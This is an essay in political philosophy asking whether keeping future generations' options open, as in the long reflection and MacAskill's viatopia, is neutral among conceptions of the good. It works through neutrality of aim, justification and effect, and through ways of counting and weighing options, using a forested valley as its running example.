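# Is Keeping Options Open for Future Generations Neutral Among Values?

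## Why people propose to keep the future's options open

People alive today can decide what people centuries from now will be able to do. They can drive a species extinct, bury nuclear waste, or write a constitution that is hard to amend. Philosophers who think about such decisions, including longtermists (people who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time), have to ask what right one generation has to choose how later ones will live. A common answer is that it should keep later people's options open and let them decide. Part of the appeal of this answer is that it seems to take no side on what a good future would be, though whether it is neutral is disputed.

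Suppose one generation controls a forested valley where nobody has ever built. It can clear the valley for a city, protect the forest forever with a law that no later parliament may repeal, or leave the valley as it is, under ordinary law, so that later generations can choose. The forest is very old, and once cleared, it would not grow back within any period that people plan for.

An option is a course of action or way of life that people could take up if they chose to. Building in the valley is an option for the successors if they could do it, even if none of them wants to. To foreclose an option is to make it impossible for later people to take up, not just unpopular or costly. Clearing the valley forecloses living beside an old forest there. If a generation left the forest standing but taught its children to find forests dull, living beside it would still be an option.

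The law, by contrast, produces lock-in, a state in which people can no longer change particular values or institutions, or can do so only with great difficulty. Lock-in can foreclose an option, but it doesn't have to. Under this law, later people would still have axes, and if enough of them were angry enough, they could throw out the constitution and build.

People who quarrel over the valley usually have different conceptions of the good, meaning views of what makes a life or a society worth having. One thinks the best lives have neighbors, trade and theaters close at hand. Another thinks wild land has worth whether or not anyone enjoys it. A third holds the valley sacred, and the successors' preferences hardly matter to her.

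### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism toward future people means making a decision that is theirs to make because we think we know better what is good for them. Many choices bind later people without being paternalistic. A generation that clears a forest because it needs houses for itself may be selfish, but it doesn't claim to know better than its descendants what is good for them. A generation is paternalistic if it builds a city because it is sure its descendants will be happier there, or forbids building because it expects that they would build out of greed and regret it.

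Forbidding on those grounds resembles an example from the philosopher Andreas Bengtson, in which people adopt constitutional policies because they do not trust future people to choose wisely. In *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, Bengtson (2019) argues that an act can be paternalistic toward a future person if it does not prevent her from coming into existence, if she could make the choice herself without significant disadvantage, and if there is no significant uncertainty, at the time of the act, about her preferences. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the popular form of the charge, which starts from how little we know about what future people will want. If Bengtson is right, deciding for people whose preferences are very uncertain may be reckless, but it is not paternalistic. We can still grant that one generation can treat later ones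 paternalistically.

The worry is much older than longtermism. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, including the constitution, to lapse after 19 years, a figure he calculated from mortality tables. James Madison and others replied that expiring laws would cause instability and violence and discourage long-term investment (Rose 2016, *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*).

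A recent version of the charge is aimed at longtermists. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site where much of the longtermist debate takes place), imagines that people of the nineteenth century had gained the power to shape our world to their values. They might have locked in their gender roles, their colonial hierarchies and their attitudes toward animals. In the essay's harder case, our descendants come to think the highest form of life is to lie in a pod, in a simulated world, with an artificial companion. The essay asks whether acting now to prevent this, which looks to us like imprisonment, would protect something of value or meddle in a choice that is not ours. It recommends working like a gardener rather than an architect, by preventing collapse, resisting lock-in, and letting later communities choose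 their own form. In the valley, that would mean leaving the forest standing under ordinary law.

Writers often conflate two reasons for keeping the future's options open. The first is respect for future generations, because the decision belongs to them and would still belong to them even if the present generation knew the right answer. The second is fear of error, because the present generation may be wrong about what is good and its successors may know better. This second reason does not depend on whose decision it is, and it would disappear if the present generation could be certain. The best-known proposals rely mainly on fear of error.

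### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have turned this thought into proposals for humanity as a whole. Ord makes his in *The Precipice* (2020), as part of a three-phase strategy that the forum post *what is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction, or of unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, is low and stays low. The Long Reflection is the second phase, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that.

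Keeping the risk of catastrophe low enough is demanding. Ord calculates that a steady risk of 1 percent per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, there would be a better than 90 percent chance that the catastrophe never happens. To make the risk fall, people would have to set up lasting safeguards before the reflection begins. Critics cited in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* doubt that anyone could do so without making some of the irreversible decisions that people are supposed to consider during the reflection.

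*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, quotes passages in which Ord writes that the Long Reflection would aim at a final answer to the question of which kind of future is best for humanity. This might be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or else the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If convergence proves impossible, the aim becomes the best conciliation between the remaining views, and in a note Ord discusses deals that would divide the galaxies between different worldviews. He guesses that centuries or more would be well spent on this before humanity commits to one vision or another. Humanity would therefore keep its options open only temporarily, so that it could choose well among them.

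MacAskill had described much the same idea in two interviews in 2018, which MichaelA (2020) excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating what is of value for 10,000 years, with the risk of extinction close to zero and nobody yet moving to the stars. He wanted "as little locked in as possible". He called it reckless to build obedient and very capable AI systems and simply tell them to figure out what is right and do it, even though he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover. He would have the AI systems supply arguments while humans keep the judgment or hand it over gradually, so for him keeping options open is partly about who decides.

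Neither man proposed a timetable. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favor of the idea, Ord has explained that he did not mean the Long Reflection as a very exact proposal. Estimates of its length have also shrunk. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that thinkers in the field now seriously consider weeks or months, because they expect AI to speed up the intellectual work. Torges doubts that what people value can change that fast.

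MacAskill's later and more general proposal is viatopia, a word he builds from the Latin for "by way of". *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. One proposal for viatopia is the long reflection. Another, which he finds in the philosopher Robert Nozick, is a world of many communities that pursue different utopias, where anyone may leave their community and no community may impose its vision on the rest.

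MacAskill contrasts the idea with two rivals. Utopians aim at an ideal end-state they have chosen, and he thinks their record is bad. Protopians, whose approach Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, solve the most urgent problem, then the next. In the valley, a utopian would build the perfect city or the eternal park, while a protopian would work on this year's housing shortage. MacAskill has some sympathy with the protopian, but he thinks the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) would raise many huge problems at once, and people would then need a way to decide which to solve first.

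A footnote to the essay gives a formal definition. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, and an outcome is the whole history of a society, so that how people reached a state can count as well as the state itself. If V is the value of the best feasible outcome, then a society S is a viatopia when

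EV(S) ≥ 0.5 × V.

Suppose V is 100 and a worthless future is worth 0. A society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. If the bad future is worth −100 instead, the expected value drops to 14, and the society falls far short of qualifying.

Two features of this definition matter for neutrality. First, it does not mention options. A society that was certain of a future worth 60, with every alternative closed, would pass the formal test, although it would hardly count as "intermediate". MacAskill treats openness as a means, putting "preserving optionality" on a provisional list of conditions that might help a society steer well, alongside goods that are useful whatever a society is aiming at. Second, the definition deliberately does not specify how to score futures. Two people with different conceptions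 of the good may give the same future 90 and −100, and so disagree about whether their own society is a viatopia. MacAskill wants people of many moral persuasions to be able to use the concept, and he sketches variants for those who reject numerical value or impartial value altogether.

### The claim of neutrality and the complaints against it

Defenders of openness can argue that people can leave the valley alone without assuming that either the forest or a city is better. Their successors can then keep the forest or build a city, as they prefer. Supporters of either option can accept this arrangement without giving up any of their beliefs, and neither side has to lose to the other today.

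Applied to humanity as a whole, the neutrality claim is closest to what MacAskill said in 2018. In interviews excerpted by MichaelA, he wanted society to commit only to things that seem extremely good "for basically whatever moral view" turns out to be correct, and whichever method of finding moral truth does. His examples were higher intelligence, better empirical understanding, a greater ability to empathize, more time and more cooperation. If such things exist, people with any conception of the good could support a policy that secured only them, each for their own reasons. MacAskill's 2026 essay is more guarded. It mentions "liberal neutrality", the ideal that the state should have no view on the moral good, only in a footnote attached to the protopian approach rather than to viatopia.

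One complaint is that the policy favors liberal, pluralist and reflective futures. MacAskill, quoted in the forum post *why viatopia is important*, says that viatopia is plausibly a society where many different moral points of view can flourish and many possible futures are still open. Someone who thinks a good society shares a single faith will not share that ideal. *Reading List Preview* objects in particular to the weight on reflection, because making reflectiveness the main test of which values have worth "can exclude the values of less-reflective people". MacAskill also hopes for deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, answered that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. The woman who holds the valley sacred has a similar grievance, because leaving the forest standing so that others may decide about it already treats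 it as something people may decide about.

Another objection is that nobody can keep options open without ranking some above others. Leaving a forested valley undeveloped preserves both the forest and the option of building a city there. But a city would itself open thousands of trades and ways of living that a forest does not, and every generation that waits loses the chance to live in it. Anyone who claims that waiting leaves more options open therefore has to count or weigh them. Ord encounters this difficulty in *The Precipice*. He proposes that we minimize lock-in, then notes that some options, such as deliberately causing our own extinction, would close off many others. He would rather delay the ability to take such options, or require a large supermajority for them, than rule them out for good, but any of these approaches requires someone to decide which options to restrict.

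The remaining complaint is that keeping options open is itself a commitment to a value. Rose argues that if we refuse to impose any of our values on future people so that they can be fully self-determined, we break our own rule by imposing the value of self-determination. Perhaps future people would be happy under their ancestors' constitution and glad to have less to choose. Rose adds that if we do not bind our children at all, they are free to bind our grandchildren. In the valley, the children may clear the forest and leave the grandchildren no choice to make. To preserve the grandchildren's choice, the founding generation would have to forbid the children to clear the forest, which comes close to the law it declined to pass. Rose concludes that "there is no way out of this kind of paternalism". He recommends a "reflective paternalism", in which people accept that they will shape the lives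 of the unborn whatever they do, and try to take those people's future right to self-determination into account now.

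## What it would mean to be neutral among values

Rose's argument that every generation imposes something on the next would settle the question if a neutral policy had to have no influence at all on later people. Few philosophers who defend neutrality require this. Most of them write about what a government may do for or against its citizens' ways of life. Arneson (1990), in *Neutrality and Utility*, starts from religious tolerance, which rules out state policies aimed at favoring one sect over another. Arneson (2003) explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that neutralists extend the same restraint to every controversy about how to live. Their opponents, perfectionists, think a state may promote good lives and discourage worthless ones.

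Arneson, who subtitled the later paper "An autopsy", also complained that critics and defenders of neutrality mean different things by it. Much the same happens in the debate about future generations. The distinctions still apply there, even though a generation is not a state and its successors can't vote against it.

### Aim, justification and effect

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) describes policy-making as a state adopting policy P with intentions I and expected effects E. People usually look for neutrality in the intentions or the effects. Patten divides intentions into a policy's aim and its justification.

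A policy has neutrality of aim if the people who adopt it do not intend it to advance one conception of the good over others. One way to test this is to imagine that the policy works but the conception it seemed to favor gains nothing, and to ask whether those people would feel they had failed. The test is based on a case in Tahzib (2019), *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, in which legislators require school prayers for the sake of social stability. They get stability, but the prayers put a generation of pupils off religion. Since the legislators have everything they wanted, promoting religion was not their aim.

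A policy has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it still support it after we remove every premise that ranks one way of living above another. The result can depend on whose reasons we examine. Tahzib distinguishes the justifications that officials gave in public from the best justification available, whether or not anyone ever gave it.

A policy can have a neutral aim without a neutral justification, and vice versa. A government might subsidize churches to fill them because it has found that churchgoers riot less. Its aim favors religion, but its justification is civil peace. Or a generation might leave the valley's future open, without caring whether it ends up as forest or city, because it believes that the best life is one people choose for themselves. Its aim is then neutral, but its justification is not. Patten finds nothing odd in this. A country may stay out of a quarrel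 between two others because it wants to please a third.

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave every conception of the good equally well placed. The test compares how each conception fares under the policy with how it would fare under some baseline. Patten, adapting Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), measures success by popularity (how many people hold a conception) and realizability (how easily they can live by it). Teaching children to find forests dull would make life beside a forest less popular, while clearing the valley would make that life unrealizable there.

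Whether the three choices in the valley pass the tests of aim and justification depends on why the generation made them. Clearing the forest passes both tests if it is done because families need houses, but fails both if it is done in the belief that city people lead finer lives. The unrepealable law passes if it is meant to prevent floods downstream and fails if it is meant to honor wilderness or a god. Even a generation that leaves the valley under ordinary law can fail on aim if it is counting on its successors to come to love the forest.

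So all three choices can pass, including the one that destroys what one side cares about. Tahzib and Patten both treat such results as a sign that good intentions are not enough. Tahzib uses the philosopher Matthew Kramer's example of Convivia, an imaginary country that makes Buddhism its state religion purely to promote civic peace. A state religion is a clear case of non-neutrality, yet Convivia's reason for adopting one is neutral. Kramer replies that officials must choose neutral means as well as neutral ends, and that these officials intentionally raise one religion above the rest. Tahzib answers that people can intend an act without intending everything the act amounts to. For example, someone can intend to thank three people without intending to thank a prime number of people.

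Tahzib seems right about intention. People who fell the trees for timber and housing know that they are ending life beside the old forest, but ending it is not part of their plan. Knowing this would do little to console their successors, however. If felling the trees is still non-neutral, it must be because of the effects.

### Why effects cannot be equal

Rawls, the most influential liberal neutralist, wrote that political liberalism abandons "neutrality of effect or influence" as "impracticable". He argued from ordinary experience that institutions always influence which beliefs gain adherents, and he thought it futile to try to counteract or even measure this influence. Patten, drawing on Arneson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka, adds that the least controversial liberal principles have unequal effects. Basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, since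 people are free to leave them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes.

Where two conceptions of the good need incompatible things, there is a stricter argument, which does not depend on sociology:

1. One conception needs the valley to be an old forest, and another needs it to be a city.
2. The valley cannot be both at once.
3. While the forest stands, the conception that needs a forest is better placed. Once a city has replaced it, the conception that needs a city is better placed.
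4. A generation that does nothing leaves the forest standing, so inaction has unequal effects too.

A generation could treat both parties equally by burning the forest and salting the ground, which would leave them equally badly off. But a quarrying company might welcome the result. As long as every possible state of the valley suits some conception of the good and frustrates another, no state treats all conceptions equally.

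Compromises do not avoid this problem. If the generation splits the valley, the city people still get a smaller city, but the woman who holds the whole valley sacred sees it desecrated. Taking turns works only if the forest comes first, and the forest can have only one turn because building the city destroys it. A coin toss would give the city and the forest equal chances, but one side would still end up with everything, and the woman would object to anyone gambling with the valley at all.

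Defenders of openness have a better reply. They can say that what matters is which options remain, and under ordinary law both do. This is roughly true for the first generation of successors, but Clark (2020), in *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, explains why it doesn't stay true. She imagines a reasonably just society with a 100-acre forest. The citizens vote to clear an acre for a basketball factory, then another the next year for a museum, and eventually 50 acres are left. None of the votes is unjust by the usual liberal standards. But nobody is going to tear down the factory to bring back the trees, while later voters can still clear any acre that conservationists save. People who have only known 50 acres will also see that as normal.

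To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose each generation has a 10 percent chance of deciding to clear the valley, whatever earlier ones decided. The chance that the forest is still standing after n generations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 percent after 10 generations and 12 percent after 20. Ordinary law therefore at first favors people who want to keep the forest, but in the long run it favors people who want a city. The forest would be more likely to survive if people became less inclined to build over time, but the policy itself does nothing to cause that.

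Patten's own solution is to look at the policy itself rather than its intentions or effects. Under what he calls neutrality of treatment, a state's policies accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever happens to those conceptions afterward. In his example, a town opens a field to any group that signs up for a team sport. The softball players benefit and the cricketers don't, because there are too few cricketers for a game, but the town has treated both groups alike. Ordinary law in the valley is neutral in much the same way, since everyone has the same right to argue and vote for the forest or the city. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because a softball game leaves the field available for cricket, whereas building the city would destroy the forest.

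So effects still matter, even if nobody can equalize them. Tahzib proposes treating neutrality as a matter of degree that depends on aims, justifications and effects, though he has no general formula for weighing them. Clark's argument suggests a minimum requirement instead, that the present generation should not make any reasonable way of life impossible for later people, though it may let ways of life go out of fashion. For example, someone today can still try to live as a samurai, unusual as that would be, because people can make swords, but nobody could be a birdwatcher in a world without birds.

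Clark admits that how much her minimum rules out depends on how narrowly we describe a way of life. People will be able to spend time outside after almost any change, but a warm decade might end skiing on real snow at a particular resort. The generation can forbid building in the valley without making urban life impossible, because cities can be built elsewhere. If it clears the forest, it makes the way of life impossible for people whose conception of the good is tied to this forest, as some Zuni people's is to the canyons and mesas of Bears Ears in the western United States. But if a sect believed that its holy city had to stand in this valley, a permanent ban on building would fail by the same standard.

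### Neutral among which values?

Almost nobody proposes neutrality among all values. *The Spirit of Anti-Neutralism* (2014), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, calls for governments to be neutral among worldviews, "at least those that are non-crazy". Rawls's *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) limits neutrality to permissible conceptions of the good, those that people can pursue while respecting the principles of justice. Patten leaves out conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination, by which he means their ability to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. He thinks that people who demand neutral treatment for such a conception contradict themselves, because they claim a fair chance to live by their own values while asking for policies that deny others the same chance.

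Whether ordinary law is neutral depends on which conceptions of the good neutrality has to cover. Suppose the woman who holds the valley sacred wants building there banned forever, whatever later voters decide. If neutrality covers every conception, ordinary law is not neutral, because it suits people who are content to let a vote decide and does not suit her. If it covers only reasonable conceptions, somebody has to judge whether hers is reasonable, and her fellow believers will probably disagree with the town council. If it covers only conceptions that respect justice, and justice forbids binding everyone to the rules of one faith, her demand does not count, and ordinary law may be neutral among the people who remain.

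Patten's charge of contradiction doesn't really apply to the woman who said that the valley was holy, because she never said that people were entitled to live by their own values. He can still exclude her, but he does so by relying on a liberal value that she rejects. He is open about this, and says that he isn't trying to give an account independent of all values.

Neutrality toward future people could mean neutrality among the values they will hold or among the values they might have held. Clark quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who imagined descendants strolling on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang. They might be perfectly satisfied, but Barry thought that something horrible would have happened to them if they didn't miss the real thing. If neutrality covers only the values people will hold, the generation that cleared the valley did not violate it as long as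 everyone later stops wanting forests. That generation could even make its policy neutral in retrospect by raising children who did not want them.

Clark avoids this by including ways of life that people "do or might value". On her view, even a unanimous vote to develop the forest would wrong later people, since they may want the forest back and be unable to restore it. They would not be wronged by a unanimous vote to spend the space budget on basketball courts, because they can change the budget.

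### Neutral compared with what?

A policy makes a conception of the good better or worse off only relative to some baseline. Tahzib considers the possible baselines and finds a problem with each. An equal number of adherents is an absurd baseline, because a government that took it literally would have to recruit Hindus in the United Kingdom, which by his figures is about 60 percent Christian and 2 percent Hindu. If the baseline is the current distribution of beliefs, earlier governments may have produced that distribution by favoring some groups.

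Ordinary law in the valley looks most neutral when the status quo is the baseline. The forest stands today, so neither party gains or loses if the present generation leaves it alone. But suppose nobody ever built there because a line of kings kept the valley for hunting and jailed anyone who tried to settle there. Then the status quo already favors the forest, and a generation that preserves it continues the kings' policy by gentler means.

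Another possible baseline is no interference, or what would happen if the generation stayed out of it. By this standard, whether a choice is neutral depends on who else is around. If loggers are waiting at the edge of the valley, a generation that does nothing will lose the forest, and any rule that keeps the loggers out interferes on the forest's behalf. It is also hard to say what staying out would involve. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that institutions that work tend to reproduce themselves and to constrain later ones. Each generation hands parliaments, property rights and "ordinary law" on to the next.

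If neutrality means giving each outcome equal prospects, ordinary law may not be neutral enough. In the invented example, the forest had a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 generations. To give it an even chance, people would have to lower the risk of clearing from 10 percent to about 3.4 percent per generation, perhaps by requiring a large majority to approve it. So a law that deliberately makes building harder than leaving the trees alone could be more neutral than one that treats the two alike. But the prospects would be even only at 20 generations. The forest would have a 71 percent chance of surviving 10 generations and a 25 percent chance of surviving 40, so somebody still has to decide which date matters.

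The generation's choice is not neutral by any of these baselines if it clears the forest itself or passes a law that successfully forbids building forever. Leaving the valley under ordinary law, the choice that is supposed to be neutral, is neutral by some of these baselines but not by others.

### Impartiality, reversibility and paternalism

Being neutral among values is different from treating people equally, though the two are easy to confuse. Patten asks us to imagine a town that uses everyone's taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility. The town lets anyone use it, but it has still favored people who like lacrosse, and those who don't have to help pay for it. A park in the valley, open to every successor on the same terms, would likewise be impartial between persons but not neutral between their conceptions of the good. Conversely, if the generation left the decision to the descendants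 of its present landowners, whatever those descendants turned out to value, it might be neutral about values but unfair to everyone else. Longtermists who give equal weight to the welfare of people in every century are impartial, but that doesn't make them neutral about what welfare is.

A reversible policy is not always neutral. A parliament can establish a church by simple majority and disestablish it the same way, but the policy favors the church while it lasts. An irreversible act can be neutral in aim and justification, as when people fell old trees to stop a fire from reaching a town. A general preference for reversible choices also tends to favor people who value things that nobody can rebuild, because clearing a slow-growing forest is harder to reverse than leaving it standing.

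A policy can also fail to be neutral without being paternalistic. The woman who wants the valley closed forever is far from neutral, but she isn't being paternalistic toward her successors if she wants it closed for the god's sake and not for their benefit. Suppose instead that a generation thinks its successors will be hasty and regret it, so it passes a law making them wait 30 years between proposing any change to the valley and voting on it. This law is paternalistic even though it takes no side between the forest and the city, and applies equally to a plan to build and a plan to make the forest a permanent reserve.

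Rose's claim that paternalism is unavoidable seems too strong, because paternalism depends on why a generation acts. Even if no generation can avoid shaping the next, many have done so without considering what would be good for their descendants.

### The senses still worth disputing

No policy could be fully neutral in its effects, so critics achieve little by showing that an open valley suits some people better than others. The post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians describes opponents who move from "neutrality is impossible" to "neutrality is wrong", reasoning that a state bound to promote some conception of the good might as well promote a true one. But if only neutral effects are impossible, it doesn't follow that aiming to be neutral is wrong. A generation that can't help influencing its successors can still refrain from trying to steer them. Some people who want to keep options open may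 still be trying to steer their successors, if they favor openness because they expect liberal and reflective societies to prevail.

Justifying neutrality is harder for its defenders. Tahzib quotes the philosopher Charles Larmore, who wanted liberals to provide a "neutral justification for neutrality". Patten doesn't offer one. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, which we owe people because of a prior commitment to their fair opportunity for self-determination. This protects him against an objection that Thomas Nagel made to Rawls's original position, the imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice. Nagel thought it presupposed "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good. In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) answers a related charge, that the neutral state favors individualistic lives because it ignores the social side of what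 is good for people. He distinguishes three versions of the charge and argues that each misreads liberal theory, though he grants that they raise neglected questions about the state, society and culture. A parallel worry is that a case for keeping future generations' options open may need the premise that choosing is good for them.

Two questions about effects also remain. Does keeping options open make any way of life impossible that another policy would have kept possible? Does it leave some conceptions of the good much worse placed than they need to be? To answer either, we have to compare one set of options with another.

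## Counting and weighing the options left open

Comparing two sets of options is easy when one contains the other. If one policy leaves later people every option that another leaves, plus at least one more, we can tell without a number that it leaves more open. The comparison is difficult when each policy closes an option that the other would keep.

Suppose a fire destroys the forest in the valley, and the generation in charge has to act before the soil washes away. It can let the river flood the valley floor every spring, which keeps the soil rich but makes the ground too soft for foundations. Later people could then farm, fish or herd there, but not build. Or it can drain the valley, which makes the ground firm but dries up the river and ruins the soil. Later people could then build a market town, a factory town, a university town or a capital. Neither choice can be undone. Telling this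 generation to keep as many options open as possible isn't enough to settle which it should choose.

Economists and philosophers have proposed many ways to compare sets of options. These methods differ mainly in how much they take people's preferences into account. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) examines measures that use no preferences, one set of preferences, or several.

### What a count assumes

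The measure that uses no preferences is a count, and by that measure draining wins by four to three. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions has to count. ("Opportunity set" is the economists' name for an option set.) Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same. In the version given by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, the conditions are:

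1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. People with only one option have no choice, whatever the option is.
2. Simple expansion monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Two options are better than one.
3. Strong independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change which of them offers more.

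If a ranking is transitive and meets all three conditions, then A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

The proof swaps options one at a time. By the first condition, farming alone ties with a factory town alone. By the third condition, adding herding to both preserves the tie, so {farming, herding} ties with {factory town, herding}. Herding alone also ties with a university town alone, so adding a factory town to both gives a tie between {factory town, herding} and {factory town, university town}. By transitivity, {farming, herding} ties with {factory town, university town}. Repeating these swaps shows that any two sets of the same size tie, so farming, fishing and herding together tie with any three of the cities.

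By the second condition, the university town and the capital together offer more freedom than the university town alone. Adding the market town and the factory town to both sets preserves this ranking, so all four cities offer more freedom than the three without the capital. Those three offer as much freedom as farming, fishing and herding, so the four cities offer more freedom than the rural options.

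This argument does not depend on what the options are. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their summary, and Barberà and colleagues, who include Pattanaik, report that the two are among the many people who find it too naive. If counting is absurd, at least one of the conditions must be wrong, and each has met objections.

Amartya Sen criticized the first condition. He imagined one world where he could only hop home from the office on one leg, and another where he could only walk. The first condition implies that he is equally free in both. Sen thought it absurd to say this of someone who would choose to walk. The second condition requires that permission to hop add to the freedom of a man who may already walk, and one can also doubt that it does.

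The third condition gives the wrong result when options are nearly identical. Having only herding as an option ties with having only a market town. If we add to each a market town identical to the first except for its blue town hall, the condition requires the two pairs to tie as well, even though one offers a choice between two ways of life and the other only a choice between two town halls.

A count also doesn't show why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a man who cannot become a football player, either because the state bars black people from the team or because he has a physical handicap. The same careers are open to him in both cases, but he has plausibly lost more freedom in the first. Similarly, the count is the same whether a landslide closed a valley or somebody's ancestors closed it on purpose.

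The first condition, however, is attractive to someone who wants to be neutral, because it prevents the present generation from claiming that its successors would have more freedom if they could only herd than if they could only work in a factory town. A defender can add that the ranking concerns only how much freedom people have, not how good their lives are. But then the case for choosing the freer valley needs another premise, that having more freedom is worth something, and this premise must hold even for people who would happily have herded anyway.

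### One city or four

Draining won by four to three only because the cities counted as four options. If they count as one, flooding wins by three to one. The philosopher Hillel Steiner's measure also depends on how the options are counted. It divides the number of actions on a list that a person is free to perform by the total number on the list. With seven ways of life on the list, flooding scores 3/7 and draining 4/7. With the cities lumped together, flooding scores 3/4 and draining 1/4.

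*The Freedom of Future People* (Schmidt 2023) argues that liberals should care about freedom in the far future. It gives an everyday example of the problem with counting options. Two wine cellars give you more freedom than two bottles of wine, though there are two of each. Schmidt sets this problem aside and assumes there is some consistent way to individuate options, that is, to decide where one ends and another begins.

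Any such way of counting may favor somebody, because people tend to draw the finest distinctions within the life they care about. A city planner could list forty kinds of city and call everything else countryside. A herder might distinguish sheep, goats, cattle and horses, each with its own seasons and skills, and find one town much like another. Draining wins by forty to one on the planner's list, while flooding wins by six to one on the herder's, once farming and fishing are included. Both may count honestly, but each has already made a value judgment in deciding what to list.

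Counting options separately only if they are different enough doesn't help much. How much the diversity of options matters has become an important line of research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, but measuring diversity requires knowing how different two options are, and the herder and the planner disagree about that as well.

We may not be able to count the options at all, because there can be infinitely many. Later people in the flooded valley could put the fence between pasture and crops anywhere they liked, and the builders of a city could say the same about its streets. Pattanaik and Xu extended their approach to some infinite sets, and one ranking that meets their conditions for those sets compares them by volume. But the volume of a set of options depends on what the axes measure, such as acres of pasture or pounds of wool.

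The political philosopher Ian Carter tries to avoid both the herder's and the planner's categories. As Schmidt summarizes his view, he individuates options by the regions of space and time that a person can occupy with her body. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021), he adds that he does not simply count these options. He aggregates over the sets of actions that a person could perform together without anyone preventing her, taking account of how likely anyone is to prevent her. The result depends on where the drained valley's inhabitants could go, when, and in what combinations, regardless of whether we call the valley one city or four.

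Carter wants a physical measure because he thinks freedom has non-specific value, the value of having options, whatever they are. If he is right, we need to know how much freedom people have, and the answer shouldn't depend on how good it is to herd or to live in a capital.

However, the measure depends on things that nobody in the valley cares about. Fencing off a large bog would reduce freedom more than locking a small shrine, and kneeling to pray counts the same as kneeling to look for a dropped coin, because both occupy the same space. It is also hard to say which policy leaves more freedom. Herders can roam the whole valley floor, while people in a city live stacked in towers and most of them can't enter most of the rooms. To compare the policies, the generation would have to estimate the floor space, locks and trespass laws of towns that nobody has designed. Carter allows that his metric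 may need revising if it departs too far from our ordinary comparisons.

Carter reports that Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, agrees that opportunity has something like non-specific value but concludes that nobody can measure it, because every choice of metric depends on an evaluative perspective. Carter replies by distinguishing three senses of "neutral". A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethical terms. It is value-neutral, relative to a list of ethical positions, if it doesn't imply that any of them is superior to the others, so value-neutrality is a matter of degree. It is value-independent if we can justify its definition without appealing to ethics. Carter thinks Sugden has shown at most that no metric is value-independent, and claims only that his own metric is value-free.

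This seems a fair reply to Sugden. Carter says there can be ethical reasons for concentrating on physical movement, but a defender of open futures can accept only those that preserve the policy's neutrality of justification. The policy would lose that neutrality if the reason were that a good life consists in moving about freely. It might stay neutral if the reason were that the herder and the planner could both check the result.

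Garnett (2015) argues in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* that liberals best honor their commitment to neutrality by keeping a pure count of options as one component of their rankings. He considers the objections that variety matters rather than number, and that nobody can decide what counts as a single option without taking a partisan view. He answers both by appealing to the liberal basis for valuing liberty. This appeal may satisfy liberals, but it is unlikely to reassure critics who say that keeping options open favors liberal futures.

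### Options that matter more than others

The bog and the shrine resemble an example in Taylor (1979), *What's wrong with negative liberty*. Charles Taylor compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. Only a minority of Londoners practiced a religion in public, while all of them had to stop at traffic lights, and Tirana probably had far fewer lights. If we only counted restricted acts, Albania might rank as freer. Hardly anyone would accept that, so Taylor concludes that judgments about freedom rely on a background view of which human purposes are significant. By the same reasoning, a generation that wiped out the whales could not make up for it by leaving its successors many trivial new options, such as more flavors of ice cream.

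Carter objects that weights like these make talk of freedom redundant. If an option counts for more the better it is, "keep options open" comes to mean "keep good options open", and we might as well say which ones are good. He discusses a compromise by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by evaluative weights. Carter thinks the objection still applies, because the weights reflect the value of being free to do one particular thing rather than another.

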